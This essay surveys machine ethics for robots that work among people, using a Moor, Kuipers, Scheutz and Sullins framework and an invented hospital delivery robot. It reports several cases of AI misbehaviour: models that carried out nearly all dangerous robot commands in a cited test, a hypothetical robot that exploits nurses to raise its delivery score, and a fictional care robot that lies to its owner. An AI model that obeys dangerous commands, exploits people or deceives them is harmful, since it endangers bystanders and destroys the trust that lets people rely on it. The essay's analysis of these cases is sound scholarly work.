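# Must a robot that works among people behave ethically, and how far below human standards can it fall?

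## Robots that share a workplace with people

A robot co-worker works in the same space as people and affects their work and safety. It might carry medicines in a hospital or sort parts beside a car production line. Some philosophers and roboticists think such a robot must behave ethically, because the people around it could not otherwise trust it. Others think careful safety engineering is enough. The dispute belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines that behave ethically, and it has become more practical as industry moves robots out of the cages where it kept them for decades.

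The classic industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence. It repeats one programmed path, and if somebody opens the gate, a switch cuts the power. The arm may be strong enough to kill, but the people who work near it need to know little more than where the fence is, because engineers planned the safety measures before it started running. A robot that works among people without a fence faces situations that its designers cannot list in advance, such as a visitor coming round a corner or a nurse leaving a trolley across a doorway. It has to respond, often without anyone there to instruct it.

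A robot that moves among people doesn't necessarily choose its own actions, though. In October 2024 Elon Musk showed several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids serving drinks at a company event and told the guests that the robots would walk among them. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), it seems clear that human operators were controlling the machines remotely. Those operators made the choices and could answer for them. Conversely, a robot that plans its own routes through a locked, empty warehouse chooses its actions but has no people around it. A robot's own conduct becomes an issue when it both chooses its actions and moves among people.

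Engineers call a robot autonomous if it makes at least some decisions about its own actions without direct human control. The research group Epoch AI counts systems as autonomous if they can perceive their environment, make decisions and act without a human controlling them. The large majority of industrial robots now in use don't qualify, because they follow a script or a remote operator. *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), the record of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a definition by the roboticist Raja Chatila, under which a system is autonomous in a given domain, and for given tasks, as long as it can accomplish those tasks despite changes in its surroundings. So a robot may be autonomous in a corridor but not on a staircase. Philosophers often use the word for a more demanding capacity, that of governing oneself by reasons one accepts. A robot can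 be autonomous in the engineers' sense without this capacity, as a robot vacuum cleaner is. What else a machine would need in order to be a moral agent is a separate dispute.

### Robots at work in 2026

On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. The company had tried it on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the robot's job, kitting, as picking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and packing them into trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. One model tracks the workflow while another drives the arms and hands, and the robot corrects its own deviations without human help, according to Infobae's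 *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). No programmer specified each movement. By the engineers' definition, Apollo 2 is autonomous at kitting. DeepMind director Kanishka Rao said that eliminating the remaining 4% of failures will be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

The 96% figure is for handling brackets and trays. DeepMind gave a different figure for working near people. Its new system checks the robot's reasoning while it acts so that it can avoid hazards, and Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These gains are large, but readers cannot tell from them how often the robot still fails to finish a job safely when someone is standing next to it, which a co-worker would want to know first.

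General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Performance varied widely by task. Every model always walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine.

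In a side experiment, the firm used a breakable dish and told the models it was fragile. Seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Long jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) describes a November test called Robots' Last Exam, in which nine models had to complete 16 jobs from beginning to end in settings such as a café and a warehouse. With a simulated robot body, none completed a single job, although the best managed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks. These models already move around buildings well, so for now a delivery robot is more realistic than a robot housekeeper.

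Even so, manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and more than 70% of them went to industrial and commercial uses, according to market research that Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026) cites.

A robot's skill at tasks does not ensure that it will refuse dangerous ones. In September 2026 the evaluation firm Robocurve connected AI models to a pair of robot arms and asked them in plain language to do dangerous things, such as mixing bleach with ammonia or jamming a screwdriver into a toaster. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one in the humanoid test, attempted 97 of 100 such requests and refused none. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request to stab a baby doll but no other requests. Many of the failures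 to complete the tasks came from clumsiness or overheating hardware, so this protection will fade as the hardware improves.

Developers can use a second model to restrain a robot. DeepMind has Gemini 4 Argon supervise the robot's decisions, and tested this setup on 1,500 prompts meant to induce a robot to do something dangerous. The supervised system resisted 98.8% of them according to UA.News and 99.5% according to Infobae. It seems that engineers can make robots refuse most dangerous orders, but people expect much more than that of a colleague.

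### Reliance and trust

People say they trust their car to start and their neighbour to water the plants, but the moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished these two attitudes by how people react when things go wrong. Someone whose car fails is disappointed, but may feel betrayed if the neighbour forgets the plants or never meant to come. Reliance, in this usage, means counting on something to work, while trust means counting on someone's good conduct.

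Kai Spiekermann of the London School of Economics applied the contrast between reliance and trust to robots at the Dagstuhl seminar. We rely on a system because we think somebody built it well, or on a person because they have good training and the right incentives. We trust in the deeper sense, as Fisher and colleagues record his argument, because we expect the other party to be committed. He also distinguished precisely specified behaviour from behaviour that nobody has written down. Reliance on closely specified behaviour fits machines most easily. He thought the hard cases concern commitment and conduct that no specification covers. Such conduct is common in a workplace full of people.

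The distinction also matters when reading the research. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of trust between people and robots. Ten did not define trust at all, and about as many used a definition of their own. A study that finds that warehouse staff "trust" a robot may have found only that they expect it to stop in time. Some psychologists measure the two separately, as performance trust (confidence that a robot is capable and reliable) and moral trust (confidence that it is sincere and ethical).

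None of this settles whether a robot is something people can properly trust. People shout at printers, but that doesn't mean a printer can let them down the way a friend can. The difference between reliance and trust does show what the two camps disagree about. If co-workers only need to rely on a robot, good engineering could in principle meet all their needs, but if they need to trust it, someone has to explain what in the machine could respond to that trust.

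### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

"Ethical robot" can mean several things, and much of the literature sorts these meanings using a scheme by the philosopher James Moor. The weakest kind in his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Any robot that could hurt or help a person fits this definition, so the label is not very informative.

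An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks the customer's balance and hands out the right amount. It has no concept of honesty, but its designers made sure that it does not cheat. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield gives the workplace example of a robot that stops when it detects a person walking in front of it.

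An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to make decisions. It can handle a variety of situations, and when principles conflict, it can resolve the conflict reasonably. Moor had to take his example from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act, and the first law forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements, but it has the features we usually ascribe to moral beings like ourselves, such as consciousness and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

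He thought that engineers who aim for full ethical agents aim too high, at least for now, and that those who settle for implicit ones are "content with too little". Only the second judgement is in dispute. Winfield regards the step from implicit to explicit agents as much bigger than the step before it, and sees a huge gulf between explicit and full agents. He argues, though, that a simple robot of his own is already an explicit ethical agent.

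It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a robot's ethics are implicit or explicit. A robot may stop for a pedestrian because a sensor trips a brake, or because it has compared the harm of a collision with the harm of arriving late. The difference shows in situations the designer did not foresee, because a built-in reflex covers only the situations it was built for. DeepMind's supervising model does not fit neatly into either category. It judges orders that no engineer listed beforehand, which is more than a cash machine does, but it does so to keep the robot within limits that the company chose.

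### Two questions and an invented robot

One question about a robot that works among people is why it might need ethical behaviour of its own, when its designers and owners already have duties towards those people and the law already protects them. A second question is what minimal ethical competence would be, meaning the least ethical ability with which a robot could acceptably work among people. The two are easy to confuse. The organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar asked whether robots will behave ethically, which they explained as behaving "as we would want them to". A cash machine meets that standard, so the standard leaves no room to ask whether a robot needs any ethics of its own.

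An invented example of a hospital delivery robot separates the two questions. The robot is a waist-high cabinet on wheels with locked drawers, and it carries medicines, samples and supplies between the pharmacy, the stores and the wards. It has cameras and distance sensors but no arms. It can speak, understand simple speech and page the staff. It chooses its own route and the order of its errands, so it is autonomous in the engineers' sense. Over a week, it meets four situations.

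(a) A visitor looking at a phone walks out of a side room into the robot's path, a metre ahead of it.

(b) A nurse tells the robot to take an antibiotic up to a ward. On the way, a stores manager tells it to turn back and fetch clean linen first, which would delay the antibiotic by half an hour.

(c) In an empty corridor, the robot clips a door frame and crushes a package sticking out of an open drawer. A pharmacist later finds the damage and asks the robot what happened.

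(d) While the robot is on an errand, an elderly patient stumbles a few metres from its route and grabs at a handrail.

A caged robot arm faces none of these situations. The first seems to need good brakes, which an implicit ethical agent could handle. The conflicting orders are harder. The rule "obey the latest order" gives the wrong result here, and "medicines first" gives the right one, but it would fail if the linen were for an operating theatre with a patient already on the table. With the crushed package, the robot's movements endanger nobody, yet a false answer can leave people feeling betrayed and not merely disappointed. The robot could not catch the man at the handrail, but it could stop, ask whether he is all right and page a nurse. It could also continue to the ward and deliver on time without touching anyone or breaking any rule about collisions.

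## The argument from trust

A nurse who sees a delivery robot roll past a stumbling patient may hesitate to send it out with medicines again. The main argument for giving robots some ethics of their own starts from reactions like this. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson warn that people could come to reject autonomous robots altogether if they suspected that intelligent robots could behave unethically.

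Other researchers have tried to explain why people would react this way and what a robot would have to do about it. No single author sets out the whole argument, but their claims fit together into six premises:

1. A robot that works among people can do its job only if they cooperate with it. (Empirical.)
2. People cooperate with a machine that makes its own decisions only if they trust it. (Partly empirical, partly a matter of what "trust" means.)
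3. An agent deserves trust only if it does not exploit people who make themselves vulnerable to it, even when exploiting them would serve its goals. (Conceptual.)
4. People judge whether an agent deserves trust largely by whether it keeps the norms of their community, including the ethical ones. (Empirical.)
5. Everyday work keeps producing situations in which ethical norms matter and which no designer foresaw. (Empirical.)
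6. If nobody settled the right response beforehand and nobody is on hand to supply it, a robot can reliably keep to the norms only by working out for itself what they require. (Conceptual.)

If all six premises are true, a robot must behave ethically for people to accept it as a co-worker, and it must sometimes judge for itself what that involves. Observation could refute the empirical premises. For instance, premise 4 would look doubtful if nurses happily went on loading a robot after watching it ignore a fall. The conceptual premises depend on what words such as "trust" and "exploit" mean, so a study of nurses could not refute them.

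### What trust is for

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan has worked out the connection between ethics and trust in the most detail. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) explains ethics by the need for trust, reversing the usual account, in which ethics leads to good behaviour and good behaviour leads to trust. In his account, members of a society who cooperate can divide up the work and share costs and risks, and so produce more together than they could separately. But cooperating makes them vulnerable, because a partner may do less than a fair share of the work or take more than a fair share of the proceeds. Cooperation therefore needs trust, and ethics, along with other social norms, is a society's way of getting its members to deserve that trust.

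His simplest example is the rule of driving on the right. Before the early 20th century, people could drive anywhere on the road, so everyone had to go slowly, and there were still jams and accidents. When nearly all drivers keep right, each can go faster with less worry. People benefit far more from norms against theft and killing, because when they can count on those norms, they spend less on protecting themselves.

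Kuipers contrasts this with the way AI textbooks define a rational agent, as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. For each action a, the agent adds up the value U of every possible resulting state s′, weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a) × U(s′)

The formula does not make the agent selfish, since U could include the welfare of everyone in the building. But engineers find such measures hard to build, and in practice U usually stands for the agent's own reward.

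Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, shows what can then go wrong by retelling the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, as a job for two partners. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, and they receive these rewards:

| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for your partner | 0 for you, 5 for your partner |
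| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 for you, 1 for your partner |

Suppose you care only about your own reward. If your partner cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So you defect whatever you expect your partner to do. Your partner reasons the same way, and you each get 1. Two people who follow the norm "do your share" get 3 each. If both pairs did the job twenty times and made the same choices each time, you and your partner would each have 20, and the two who follow the norm would each have 60.

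A well-known reply from game theory is that partners who meet repeatedly have a selfish reason to cooperate, because defecting today loses them cooperation tomorrow. Kuipers accepts that this can work but considers the results fragile, since they depend on implausible assumptions about what agents can remember and infer. He would rather change the utilities by adding a bonus for being trustworthy and a penalty for betraying trust. With the rewards above, cooperating becomes the better choice in every case if the bonus and the penalty add up to more than 2. If they add up to only 1.5, an agent still does better by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Kuipers admits that his remedy is sensitive to the values chosen. A designer who sets them slightly too low could build a robot that exploits the people who cooperate with it.

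### Exploitation without selfishness

A robot can exploit people without wanting anything for itself, if its objective leaves them out. Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation*, warns that an algorithm whose utility measure ignores trust and other people's welfare will deliberately choose actions that exploit their vulnerabilities. If the hospital scored its delivery robot on deliveries per hour and let it learn from experience, the robot might discover that staff flatten themselves against the wall when it doesn't slow down. Each time, it would gain a few seconds by delaying a nurse. Before long the nurses might block its way with trolleys on purpose, or carry the medicines themselves.

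In this example the people become vulnerable before the robot does anything for them, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players choose at the same time. A game in Kuipers's lecture slides, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, is a closer match. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the combined $15 into $40, then either split it equally or keep it all. A Bob who maximizes his own dollars keeps the $40. Alice expects this, so she keeps her $10 and Bob is left with $5, although each could have had $20. A ward manager deciding whether to send urgent samples by robot is in Alice's position. If the manager expects the robot to sacrifice the samples to its delivery score, the robot won't get the work, and the hospital loses whatever it could have done. Kuipers concludes that people should give robots no more power than the trust they have earned.

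To avoid both exploitation and missed opportunities, people need to know which partners they can trust. A norm-follower who meets a maximizer in the dilemma gets 0, the worst result in the table. Kuipers argues that norms help here too, because people learn from them how to be trustworthy and which behaviour in others is evidence of trustworthiness. Some norms, such as keeping promises, protect people directly. Others, such as customs of dress and table manners, do little except signal group membership, and people tend to presume that members of their own group are trustworthy. Kuipers notes that this also encourages discrimination against outsiders. A robot starts as an outsider with no upbringing or reputation, so people have little besides its conduct to judge it by. But robots that share software also share a reputation. Kuipers expects people to learn quickly whether to trust self-driving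 cars, because one car's behaviour is evidence about all the others with the same ethical knowledge. One bad incident could presumably damage trust in a whole fleet just as quickly.

Kuipers writes that if a robot can't meet the responsibilities of a member of society, society won't let it take part. Exclusion will matter to the robot's designers, manufacturers and owners, though not to the robot itself, and he thinks this gives them enough reason to hold it to those responsibilities.

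In their book *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi challenged the idea that cooperation needs trust. In their sense, I trust you only if I think you have made my interests partly your own, and plenty of successful cooperation happens without that. Kuipers answers that they define trust too narrowly. He prefers a definition from management research, in which trust means accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations about "the intentions or behavior of another". He adds that some other examples of cooperation without trust depend on a credible threat of punishment, which removes the risk of exploitation.

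His reply saves the premise that people must trust a robot before they will cooperate with it, but the broad definition of trust includes much of what Baier and Spiekermann would call reliance. Under that definition, a nurse trusts the robot as soon as she accepts some risk because she expects it to behave well, whether she is counting on its brakes or its character. Kuipers himself says that he trusts his climbing rope, though in a "subtly different" sense. In 2023 he wrote that trusting an AI's decisions was for the time being like trusting the rope, because such trust depended on reliable performance by a single fixed criterion. That description fits a simple route planner better than the language models that can now steer humanoids. Still, if trust in a robot can be of this kind, a robot could earn it by performing well, and the case for ethics has to come from what performing well among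 people involves.

### Norms make an agent predictable

The psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University argues in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that people use norms to work out what to do, what is likely to happen next and whose job something is. Human behaviour varies widely, yet people find each other fairly predictable, partly because they constantly infer what others want and believe, and partly because norms rule out most of what others could do. A robot that could make the same inferences and knew the same norms would be much better at predicting the people around it.

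Malle is mainly interested in how well the robot can predict people, but his reasoning also applies to how well people can predict the robot. The roboticist AJung Moon has studied what a delivery robot should do when a person wants the lift it needs. If our hospital robot gives way to a patient on a trolley and otherwise waits its turn, porters can guess what it will do without reading its manual. If it instead follows a rule they don't know, chosen because it saves time on average, they have to study the robot's behaviour or keep clear of it.

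Malle grants that machines already have a simple morality. An iron that switches itself off after a while prevents harm, and preventing harm is one of the main functions of morality. He thinks a robot must have such safety features, but that they won't be enough once it makes its own decisions. In his view, it has to make its own decisions because human behaviour is too changeable for anyone to program the right responses in advance. He thinks the task can be kept manageable, since a robot in a care home needs to know how to behave there but not in a kindergarten.

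A robot can be predictable without being ethical, though. Staff could learn to predict a robot that never gives way to anybody, but they would resent having to get out of its way. Malle's argument explains why a robot should follow the norms that people already know, but explaining why those norms should also be decent requires Kuipers's point about exploitation.

### Situations that nobody planned for

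A designer might accept all this and write the relevant norms into the machine. Whether that would work depends on how often the robot meets something the designer didn't think of. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine, and that separate companies and teams build its components. Perhaps no one fully understands how the whole machine will respond to a complex flow of new inputs, and engineers often cannot predict what a system will do in a new situation. If an autonomous machine hurts someone without registering the harm, we may have no more reason to blame it than to blame a toaster that catches fire, but, as Allen and colleagues remark, that doesn't protect the person it hurts. To minimise harm, the machine has to recognise possible harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly.

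The roboticist Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University makes a stronger claim in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. He argues that any ordinary decision can turn into a morally charged one, in which whatever the robot does, including nothing, may harm somebody. He imagines a warehouse robot that detects a worker close by and stops, as its designers intended. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and gets hurt. He also imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is resting on it, and the cat jumps off in fright and sprains its ankle. Both machines have built-in precautions, which makes them implicit ethical agents in Moor's scheme, but neither detects the harm it has caused, so neither can learn from it.

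Scheutz then tries to repair a robot of this sort with simple additions. Suppose the robot has a rule, "in situation S, do action A", and A is wrong in S. The programmer adds a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check before it acts. Now the robot does nothing in S, which may also be wrong. So the programmer adds inaction to the list and tells the robot to take the best action that remains. In some situations none remains. The robot could then choose the forbidden action with the highest utility, but a utility function that leaves out moral values doesn't distinguish minor wrongs from grave ones. The programmer can add moral costs to the function, but the robot still has to balance them against its other costs. If it puts too much weight on saving energy, it might wait for help instead of carrying a badly wounded person to hospital.

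Scheutz argues that even a robot with an excellent moral utility function would run into dilemmas. One of his examples is a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would do no harm, but it can't reach the supervisor because the connection is down. It must either break the rule or let the patient suffer needlessly. A human carer would consider how bad the pain was, how strict the order was and whether the supervisor would accept the explanation afterwards. Scheutz concludes that robots need to represent obligations, norms and values explicitly and reason about them, which would make them explicit ethical agents.

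His examples don't all support this equally well. The warehouse robot needed to predict better where the worker was heading, and the vacuum cleaner needed to detect the cat. Better sensors and prediction might have prevented both injuries without any moral reasoning. But in the painkiller case, the robot already has the facts it needs and lacks only a way to weigh a rule against the reason for having it. Scheutz also shows that any situation *can* become morally charged, but not how often this happens. An owner has much less reason to build moral reasoning into a robot that meets such a dilemma once in ten years of work than into one that meets a dilemma every shift.

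The Andersons' examples suggest that at least minor conflicts would be common. In one, two care home residents want the television remote at the same time to watch different programmes. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that he saw his favourite show yesterday. A wrong decision wouldn't endanger anyone's life, but a robot that made such mistakes every day would not be welcome for long. The Andersons think it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to program the right answer to every such case in advance. Forbidding the robot to do anything that might raise an ethical concern would be easier, but would also stop it from doing a lot of useful work. They want the robot to apply general principles to new cases, so that it could cite those principles when someone asks it to justify its actions.

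### What the hospital robot would have to do

The robot must stop when the visitor with the phone steps out, but Kuipers would also expect it to anticipate such a visitor. A good driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars slows down before any child appears, and Kuipers wants self-driving cars to learn to do this from near misses. By that standard, the hospital robot should already be moving slowly past the doors of side rooms. It should also allow for the people behind it. Google's self-driving cars used to stop at yellow lights, and human drivers ran into the back of them. The cars were legally blameless, but Kuipers thinks they should have taken account of what other drivers expected and flashed their brake lights to signal that they were going to stop. A designer can foresee doorways and people following behind, so the robot needs to behave considerately here but doesn't need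 to reason morally.

The conflicting orders about the antibiotic and the linen require more of the robot. It has to notice that obeying the stores manager could harm a patient, who isn't present and has given no order. A ranking of errands would settle most such conflicts. Where the ranking fails, as it does with linen for an operation in progress, the robot must compare the two harms, or realise that it can't and page someone who can. In either case, it owes an explanation to the person whose errand has to wait. Scheutz mentions his own experiments, in which people accepted a robot's disobedience to serve the team's goal as long as the robot justified it.

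The pharmacist in the crushed-package example is vulnerable because she didn't see what happened and has only the robot's word. If admitting a breakage always lowers the robot's score, lying is the equivalent of defecting in Kuipers's game. He uses the film *Robot & Frank* as a warning. In it, a care robot lies to its owner to get him to cooperate and explains that his health comes before its other directives. Even when a robot lies for someone's own good, people are left unable to believe it. Here the robot needs to be honest and able to explain its actions, and designers could achieve much of that with a fixed rule that it must report what its sensors recorded.

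The patient at the handrail has no dealings with the robot. Allen and colleagues raise almost the same case when they ask whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid even if that delays its owner's tasks, but they don't answer the question. The argument from trust gives an answer. Kuipers's explanation for the norm of caring for people who can contribute nothing in return is that it creates trust, since everyone can then count on help when they need it themselves. A robot that passes a man in trouble shows everyone on the ward that they can't count on it, so the robot should stop and get help. A designer could write a rule for falls, but it is harder to write one for every way in which a sick person might need help, or to say in advance which errands are too urgent to interrupt.

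### Conforming, reasoning and being a moral agent

Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The most modest is that a robot must conform to norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, argue that no human community can exist without norms, so robots that enter one must conform to norms too. Premises 1 to 4, about cooperation, exploitation and reputation, are enough to support this conclusion. It makes no difference how the robot conforms, so a hospital robot with a long rulebook and good sensors would meet the requirement.

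How much conformity people demand before they accept a machine is an empirical matter, and the history of driverless trains suggests that it varies. The London Underground first tested them in 1964, but rail workers objected, passengers doubted their safety, and for decades human drivers kept control of the trains through stations. By 2006, according to Allen and colleagues, a growing safety record in several cities had begun to overcome the resistance, though they were sure that most passengers still believed some crises needed human judgement. Driverless trains apparently won people over mainly by being safe, but a robot in a corridor has many more ways to offend people than a train on rails does. People can also trust a machine that doesn't deserve it, so a robot could win acceptance without behaving well. Kuipers counts overtrust as a danger for this reason, but it also weakens any argument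 that moves directly from what people will accept to how a robot must behave.

The conclusion that a robot must reason about norms also depends on premises 5 and 6, that designers can't foresee everything and that nobody else is available to decide. Wallach's *The Conscience Of The Machine* distinguishes operational morality, where designers can predict every situation the machine will meet, from functional morality, where they can't and the machine must assess its options itself. Whether a robot needs to reason about norms therefore depends on where it works. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* also allows an alternative, which is to stop extending autonomous robots to an ever wider range of activities, and critics of machine ethics prefer some version of it. Where ethicists disagree about what is right, the Andersons think machines should not make autonomous decisions at all. That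 leaves the robot to reason about cases that nobody foresaw but on which informed people would agree, such as the stumbling patient. Most of Scheutz's dilemmas fall outside this group because human judgement on them varies, so he and the Andersons disagree about the cases he considers most important.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the robot must be a moral agent, a being that can take responsibility for what it does. Kuipers says that following social norms does not require this. Allen and colleagues want machines that act *as if* they were moral agents, and they agree on that goal even though they disagree about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. Wallach adds that a robot need not simulate how humans make moral decisions. Moor hopes for robots that act "on the basis of a moral understanding", at least in limited situations. Such robots would do more than conform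 to norms, but they might still be unable to take responsibility for their actions.

The six premises do not establish that a robot must be a moral agent. That conclusion would also require that people can properly trust only something committed to treating them well, as Spiekermann's deeper sense of trust implies, and that only a moral agent can have such a commitment. Kuipers's definition avoids this step because it lets expectations about behaviour count as a basis for trust.

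## Sullins, Abney and Asaro on what a robot needs

People expect ethical conduct only from something they think is capable of it. If a nurse says that a delivery robot ought to have stopped for a stumbling patient, she needs some idea of what a robot must have for that "ought" to apply to it as well as to its owner. Three philosophers give very different answers. John Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, thinks it applies if people can make sense of the robot's behaviour only by treating it as intentional and responsible. Keith Abney, in "Robotics, Ethical Theory, and Metaethics" (2012), focuses more on what should guide the robot, and prefers a good character to a set of rules. Peter Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, first considers people and machines together, and expects more of the robot itself only as its abilities grow.

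### Sullins's three tests

Sullins asks what happens to a human nurse's moral duties to patients if a robot takes over the work. He defends the view that the situation is as much a moral one as before. One alternative is that people mistakenly talk of the robot's duties because it looks human or has clever programming. Another is that the situation is partly moral, but the robot lacks something that a full moral agent has.

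Sullins claims only that a robot can sometimes be a moral agent, alongside the people who build, sell and use it. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, we blame the user. Sullins accepts this reasoning for remote-controlled robots, because their operators do the moral reasoning for them, but he thinks it is too simple for autonomous robots. The programmers of an autonomous robot share responsibility for what it does, much as parents influence their children's decisions without being the only cause of them.

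Sullins separates moral agency from personhood, because many people would object that a moral agent has to be a person and that no robot is one. In his view, a robot is a moral agent if, from "a reasonable level of abstraction", it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

Sullins borrows the idea of levels of abstraction from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who in 2004 proposed a "mind-less morality" for artificial agents. A level of abstraction is, roughly, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Someone who studies a nurse as a system of muscles and nerve signals will find only mechanical operations, while her colleagues, who look at what she says and does on the ward, will see an agent. Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if, at the chosen level, it interacts with its surroundings,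 adapts to them and keeps some independence from them. They call an agent's action morally bad if it does more harm than people will tolerate, without first settling whether the agent has free will or a mind.

Sullins's autonomy test uses the engineers' sense of the word, so the hospital robot would fail while a technician steered it out of a jammed lift. The better a robot achieves its goals by itself, the more agency Sullins ascribes to it. But bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous in this sense too, and he doesn't think anyone should hold them responsible.

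The intention test is harder to pass. The robot's behaviour must be so complex that observers have to explain it in everyday terms, as intending good or harm, and its actions must look deliberate. A thermostat fails because there is a simpler explanation of its behaviour than that it "wants" the room warm. Sullins doesn't require proof that the robot really has intentions, since philosophers can't agree on a proof for humans either.

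A robot passes the responsibility test if people can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. This responsibility would usually come with a social role. If a robot carer's behaviour makes sense only when we ascribe to it the belief that it has a duty to its patients, Sullins calls it a moral agent. He adds that the belief can be merely apparent, and that the robot may have no consciousness or soul, as long as these "beliefs, or programs" move it to solve the moral problems it meets.

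Sullins accepts apparent beliefs in a robot because he thinks people judge each other on the same evidence. We can't inspect a colleague's intentions, so we observe what she does and assume she means it. Requiring a robot to have real beliefs would hold it to a test that no human has to pass. This is a good point about how we deal with strangers, but we also know that other people are built much as we are, which gives us a reason to think their behaviour has the same sort of causes as ours. We have no such reason with a robot that is built differently.

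The results of the tests also depend heavily on who is observing the robot. A nurse who sees it stop beside a man at a handrail may be able to explain this only by assuming that it takes its duty to patients seriously. The programmer who wrote the rule "if a person falls, stop and page" can explain the stop by that rule, without assuming that the robot has any responsibility. Sullins would say that the nurse's level of abstraction is the reasonable one for judging a colleague, though he gives no general method for choosing a level. He says that a robot that seems autonomous from many points of view is a more robust moral agent than one that seems so from a few.

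It isn't obvious how much Sullins requires of a moral agent. He writes that a robot carer would be a full moral agent if its programming were complex enough for it to understand its part in the health system's responsibility to the patient. No such machine was on sale in 2006, yet he concludes that even the modest robots of that time were moral agents of a sort, at some levels of abstraction. The two statements are compatible only if moral agency comes in degrees, which Sullins seems to accept. In his view, a robot that has autonomy and intentionality but falls short of full agency deserves some consideration, so people need a good reason to destroy it, but they needn't treat it as an equal. Most of the blame for what it does belongs to its owners and operators, as with a guard dog.

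The roboticist Ronald Arkin complained that this position needlessly complicates the question of who is responsible when a robot does something immoral. In a later version of the paper, Sullins replies that robots that are our full moral equals are still some way off, but that we must watch how the machines develop and grant them that status as soon as they deserve it. This reply is about fairness to future robots, whereas Arkin was worried about who is responsible for the harm robots do now. The comparison with guard dogs is a better answer to him.

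### PERI and the engineered mind

The logician Selmer Bringsjord thinks no robot will ever be a moral agent. His example is PERI, a robot in his laboratory that can either hold on to a globe, which represents doing something good, or drop it, which represents doing something bad. A program written by people determines which it does. The programmers could add a random element, and PERI might then surprise them, but its action would still not be its own decision, because it would result from chance.

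Sullins replies that our own beliefs and desires come from culture, education and brain chemistry, so an argument that disqualifies PERI because of its origins also disqualifies us. He concludes that the strong kind of free will Bringsjord demands is irrelevant, since humans may lack it as well as robots. This reply shows that Bringsjord needs a better reason for treating humans and robots differently, but not that no such reason exists. Joseph Nadeau, whom Sullins also discusses, even expected robots to be the first truly moral agents on earth, because he thought an action was free only if the agent had fully reasoned it out by strict logic, which human brains don't do.

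Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, offer Bringsjord's side a better reason. They note that critics of robot responsibility tend to argue that it requires a capacity present robots lack, such as consciousness, and that roboticists then promise to build that capacity into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that engineers do build a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and reflects critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible for what it does, because of how it came by these capacities.

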